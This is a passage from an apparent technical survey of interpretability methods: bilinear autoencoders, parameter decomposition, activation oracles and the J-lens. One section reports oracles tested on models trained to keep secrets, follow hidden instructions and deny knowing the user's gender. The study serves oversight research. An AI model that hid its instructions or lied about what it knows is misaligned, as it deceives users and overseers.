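The researchers trained three versions on every other layer of the 800-million-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Each latent was a single square in the first version, could combine a few squares in the second, and could combine any number in the third. In every layer tested, the error fell from the first version to the second and again from the second to the third. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has many multidimensional features. But each version can do almost everything the previous one can, so one would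 expect lower error from the extra freedom alone.

The shapes of the latents also depend on whether combinations are limited to a few squares. With the limit, five dimensions captured most of what a typical latent at layer 18 responded to, and many latents were close to one-dimensional. Without it, latents typically spread over many dimensions. Dooms and colleagues say that simple shapes don't emerge unless the training requires them. A researcher therefore has to decide how complex a feature can be, but doesn't need to know which concepts or roles to look for.

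Some of the latents they picked out involve context. One separates uses of "in" according to whether a time or a place comes next, and another places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers have not yet tested whether changing such latents changes the model's output. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, did not test this either and listed causal tests as future work. The experiments on weekdays showed that a shape can be easy to see in the activations even if the model doesn't use the space between the points.

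Bilinear autoencoders leave open how a dictionary should divide up a network's features. When Dooms and colleagues varied only the sparsity penalty, individual latents were 15–50% similar between autoencoders, while the spaces they covered together were over 90% similar when the penalties were close. The researchers conclude that finding the true division may matter less than finding the one that is easiest to interpret, provided it reconstructs the activations about as well.

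### Synthetic bindings, echoes and pairs of tokens

Wattenberg and Viégas ended their survey with a list of proposed experiments, and later studies have done parts of some of them. One proposal was to build artificial activations with a known form of binding and check what dictionary learning finds. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations, but theirs were simple sums with no roles. McCoy and colleagues built models with and without systematic binding and used them to check the tensor product formula. The formula extended to new combinations of role and filler only in the models with systematic binding. This is a useful control for their method, but it doesn't show what an SAE would find in activations built with outer products, XOR or random ID vectors.

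Another proposal was to look for one linear map that pairs up a large number of echo features. With a fixed list of roles, the tensor product formula amounts to additive binding, so it contains such maps. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested whether such a map carries over to new words when they fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject. For most of the networks they studied, accuracy on the missing combinations was well above the best possible without systematic binding. If three combinations are new, for example, knowing the three words but not their places gives a one in six chance of getting all three right. The exceptions included GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

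These tests come close to the survey's proposal, but they start from labelled words. Finding echoes in an existing dictionary would be harder because no one would have labelled which latents belong together, and feature splitting and absorption might leave some latents without a clear counterpart.

Wattenberg and Viégas also suggested training dictionaries on the difference between two tokens' activations. The tensor product formula, PolySAE and bilinear autoencoders don't do this, because they all approximate one activation at a time. Training on differences could help find relations that appear only when tokens are compared, such as distances in a parse tree. But even a 128-token passage has 8,128 pairs, most of which have no interesting relation, so someone has to decide which pairs to include.

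Differences alone would not solve the problem of ID vectors. Suppose that "Alice" and "France" carry the same ID vector, and that "Thailand" carries a different one. Subtracting France's activation from Alice's cancels the ID, while subtracting Thailand's leaves a remainder. If the model chose its IDs arbitrarily in each text, this remainder would point in a different direction each time, and an SAE trained on differences would have no stable direction to learn. Its length would still be informative. With A_id as the matrix that picks out the ID, the quantity

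‖A_id(tᵢ − tⱼ)‖²

is zero for a bound pair and positive for the others. This is a sum of squares, so a bilinear autoencoder trained on differences could in principle represent it with one composite latent.

In the language models that Feng and Steinhardt studied, a person and their country can carry different but matching ID vectors, so subtracting one from the other would not cancel them. An autoencoder would then need to take both activations together as input, so that it could learn products between the entries of one and the entries of the other. The matrix H in propositional probes contains the weights for such products, but Feng and colleagues could estimate it only because they already knew which names and countries belonged together.

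## What can methods without a sparse dictionary find?

SAEs, PolySAEs and bilinear autoencoders all learn from activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a LessWrong post written at Apollo Research, argues that this may be a fundamental problem, because a method that breaks up each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that help describe how the activations are distributed. These may differ from the features the model uses in its computations.

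Suppose a layer represents objects that are red or blue and round or square. Each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and all four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with four latents could learn the two colours and the two shapes, with two latents active for each object, or it could learn "red round", "red square", "blue round" and "blue square", with one active for each object. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the dictionary of combinations has the lower sparsity penalty. If later layers read the colour and ignore the shape, an SAE that learned the combinations has learned units the model doesn't use. But if a later neuron responds only to red squares, the model does use that combination. The activations are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which dictionary is right.

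In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a defender of the post agrees that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". The argument is also weaker against methods that account for later computation, such as SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions. But it does mean that an SAE could explain all the variance and still miss the model's features. Heap and colleagues' result is consistent with this worry, since their SAEs often scored about as well on networks with random weights, which have learned no computations, as on trained ones.

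### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called VPD, which writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It turns an activation x into (v_c·x)u_c, so it reads along v_c and writes along u_c. The matrix Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can act on features in superposition.

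There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. VPD looks for one in which the network needs only a few subcomponents on any one token. A second network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g_c, a number between 0 and 1, for every token. The researchers then run the original model with altered weights

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

and treat Δ as a further component with an importance of zero. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength from absent to fully present, and the model's output should not change.

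The training loss has five terms. Two measure the KL divergence between the original output and the output with altered weights, one for random choices of m and the other for choices an optimizer made to maximize that divergence. The third pushes the importances towards zero. The fourth adds a penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens, and the fifth keeps Δ small.

Testing many choices of m is much stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose that one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important. The stricter test also rules out decompositions that fit the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. For example, one could build a separate component for each training text that reproduces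 the model's output on that text, and declare all the others unnecessary there. This fails once components made for other texts can be switched back on.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including those that act on features in superposition and those that need several dimensions. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the earliest of these methods, APD, estimated which components mattered most on each input, added up the top k, and trained the sum to reproduce the network's output. Its successor introduced random removal of components. A theoretical toy model also exposed a weakness. It has 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time, and eight circuits that share neurons can merge into a single subcomponent without raising the average importance. A penalty on frequently used subcomponents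 is meant to break up such mergers.

### How far has parameter decomposition scaled?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (all except the embeddings) into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Each token needed 205 of them on average.

The decomposition leaves a good deal unexplained. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also greatly distort the model's output in some combinations. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable, but they don't think complete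 robustness is desirable, because such a search can exploit small amounts of interference that would hardly ever matter in practice.

VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that makes SAE latents hard to count. In runs with half to four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder latents on the same model grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This stability gives some support to the idea that a network has a definite list of parts, although the list VPD finds could still be incomplete.

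Its treatment of attention is the most relevant to relations between tokens. If a head's query matrix has subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ and its key matrix has subcomponents s_d r_dᵀ, the attention score between tokens i and j is

Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·xᵢ)(u_c·s_d)(r_d·xⱼ)

leaving aside the rotation that encodes distance. Each term depends on both tokens, as the matrix H does in propositional probes. In the 67-million-parameter model, for example, a key subcomponent that is active on "it" works with a query subcomponent that is active on forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. If a model matches people to countries by comparing ID vectors, the weights that make the comparison should appear in pairs like these, even if the IDs give an SAE no stable direction to learn. Bushnaq and colleagues did not look at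 binding, so this remains a possibility.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method, ASPD, to larger models. They argue that weights alone leave too many possible decompositions, and that activations can show which ones the model uses on real text. ASPD trains a dictionary on activations while splitting a weight matrix into subcomponents. Each latent in the dictionary switches its own subcomponent on or off, and the active subcomponents have to reproduce the matrix's output, Wx.

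Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose one matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen-3-8B. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. ASPD scored 62% on the Gemma matrix and 57% on the Qwen matrix, while their own runs of VPD scored 20% and 22%, where guessing would score 20%. The largest model in which they decomposed every layer was GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices. ASPD reaches this scale partly by dropping VPD's requirement that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination, so the two methods' results are not equally strong evidence about the network's mechanisms.

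In GPT-2, ASPD recovered parts of the circuit that picks the right name in the task with Mary and John. One attention head helps later heads avoid the repeated name. Removing a single pair of subcomponents from that head's weights largely suppressed the attention pattern it uses to do this. The pair's inputs included subcomponents in earlier heads that respond to repeated names. Some subcomponents were less specific than the task requires. For example, one represented "token following a name" rather than "token following John".

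It's hard to find a case in this work where these methods found something that an SAE on the same model had missed. Researchers already knew the circuit in GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both on matching objectives. Cao and colleagues trained separate SAEs to check whether each subcomponent's meaning matched the SAE latent it affected most, so a subcomponent for something the SAE had missed would have counted against ASPD. ASPD also depends on a dictionary of its own, so a mechanism that acts on a feature with no latent in that dictionary can't have its own subcomponent.

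### Asking a model about another model's activations

A very different approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models for this. The copy, called an oracle, receives a prompt with several placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h:

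h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but discards its length. The training data contained about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

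The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For models that gave hints about a word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading the models' internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. The earlier researchers' tools included SAEs. The oracle also beat an SAE-based method that had been the best at reading the user's gender from a model trained to deny knowing it.

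This is the closest result to a direct win over SAEs on the same model, but it doesn't show that the SAE lost the information. The latents may have contained it in a form that the SAE-based procedure failed to use. Because an oracle accepts any vector, a researcher could test this by giving it the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error e separately. If the oracle's output revealed the secret when given e but not when given x̂, the dictionary would have missed the secret.

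### Who supplies the answer?

An oracle is itself a language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge. If an activation represents Paris and nothing else, the oracle can still answer "France" when asked which country the city is in. The problem is worse for relations. If the oracle receives the activations for every token of "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand", it may be able to reconstruct the sentence and work out from it where Bob lives. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that the original model had linked Bob to Thailand.

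Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with facts that appear neither in the text nor in the oracle's training. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then collected activations from a prompt containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle, which was trained on the model as it was before this fine-tuning, had to name the person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The oracles must therefore be reading some information from the activations, but either they miss most of it or most of it isn't there. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the knowledge may not be stored in a form that is easy to read.

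Activation oracles often give wrong answers, and they don't learn during training to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests of the Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. It describes one remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. This should remove random guesses, but it wouldn't catch an oracle that always fills a gap in the same way.

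An oracle's negative answer is also unreliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle therefore has its own dark matter, which may differ from an SAE's. Giving the oracle more activations may help it report some of the concepts it misses. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, takes in activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. But more activations also make it easier for the oracle to reconstruct the text and answer from that.

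### The part that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, the dictionary that Dawlah and colleagues tested. The J-lens involves no second model. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activation h at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

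J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

These words can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the top words at one token were "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The directions for these words also affect what the model reports. If it has silently chosen soccer as its sport, swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction makes it report rugby.

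The paper defines an activation's J-space component as the part that a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, can reconstruct. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, far less than an SAE usually explains, because the J-lens directions are not chosen to reconstruct activations.

The researchers tested what the rest does by splitting the vector for a concept, such as a particular sport, into its J-space component and the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. They scaled the two parts to the same size and used each to try to change what the model reported. Swapping one concept's J-space component for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure J-lens directions. Swapping the remainders did so in only 5% of trials, and in none once the researchers prevented later layers from writing the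 concept back into the J-space.

The model still uses the remainder. According to Anthropic, Claude can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar when it can't use its J-space, but it loses more complex abilities. Another experiment shows how the J-lens can miss a property the model is using. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top J-lens words at any token. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" was among the top J-lens words at three tokens of the same passage.

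The content a model can't put into words therefore differs from the content an SAE can't reconstruct. An SAE could have a latent for "an adjective comes next" and reconstruct that part of the activation well, even if the model can't put it into words. Conversely, the J-lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so it might detect a rare concept for which an SAE has no latent. This works only for concepts that a single token can name, which excludes, for example, most San Francisco coffee shops. The J-lens also produces these directions automatically, so having one for "capybara" is not evidence that the network has a capybara feature.

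### Testing for a relation from the outside

Decoders and decompositions both need access to the network's internals. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a model's behaviour can also indicate dark matter, by showing that the model must represent a relation whose representation nobody has found. A model must not be able to pass the test just by recognizing the right words.

Take four short texts about a duck and a capybara, each followed by the question "Which animal is underneath?"

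| Text | Correct answer | Always answer "capybara" | Answer with the second animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is on the capybara. | capybara | right | right |
| The capybara is on the duck. | duck | wrong | right |
| The capybara is under the duck. | capybara | right | wrong |
| The duck is under the capybara. | duck | wrong | wrong |

A model that answers as if the larger animal were always underneath gets two right, and so does one that relies on the order of the names. The first two texts contain the same words, as do the last two. If the model's answer depended only on which concepts were present, it would give the same answer for both texts in a pair and get at most one right. Scoring reliably above 50% therefore requires information about which animal has which role. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16, so a researcher would repeat the test with many other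 animals, objects and relations.

A model that gets every set right must represent the relation somewhere by the time it answers, but the test doesn't show where. The relation may be in the activation of the word "duck", in the full stop, or only in the final token after the question. The model may hold only the words and their positions until the question arrives, and then use attention to work out the relation. In that case, a search of the animal tokens for a "duck on top" direction would find nothing. The test also doesn't show which form the relation takes. Echo features, ID vectors and outer products could all produce perfect scores, although they pose very different problems for a dictionary.

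Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found models that gave wrong answers even though their activations contained the right relation, so a low score on a model's answers doesn't show that the relation is missing from its activations.

A perfect score also doesn't show that an SAE has missed anything, because its dictionary may contain echo features that nobody has recognized. The substitution test could help check this. If the model still named one of the two animals every time but its accuracy fell to 50%, the reconstruction would have preserved the animals but not their roles.
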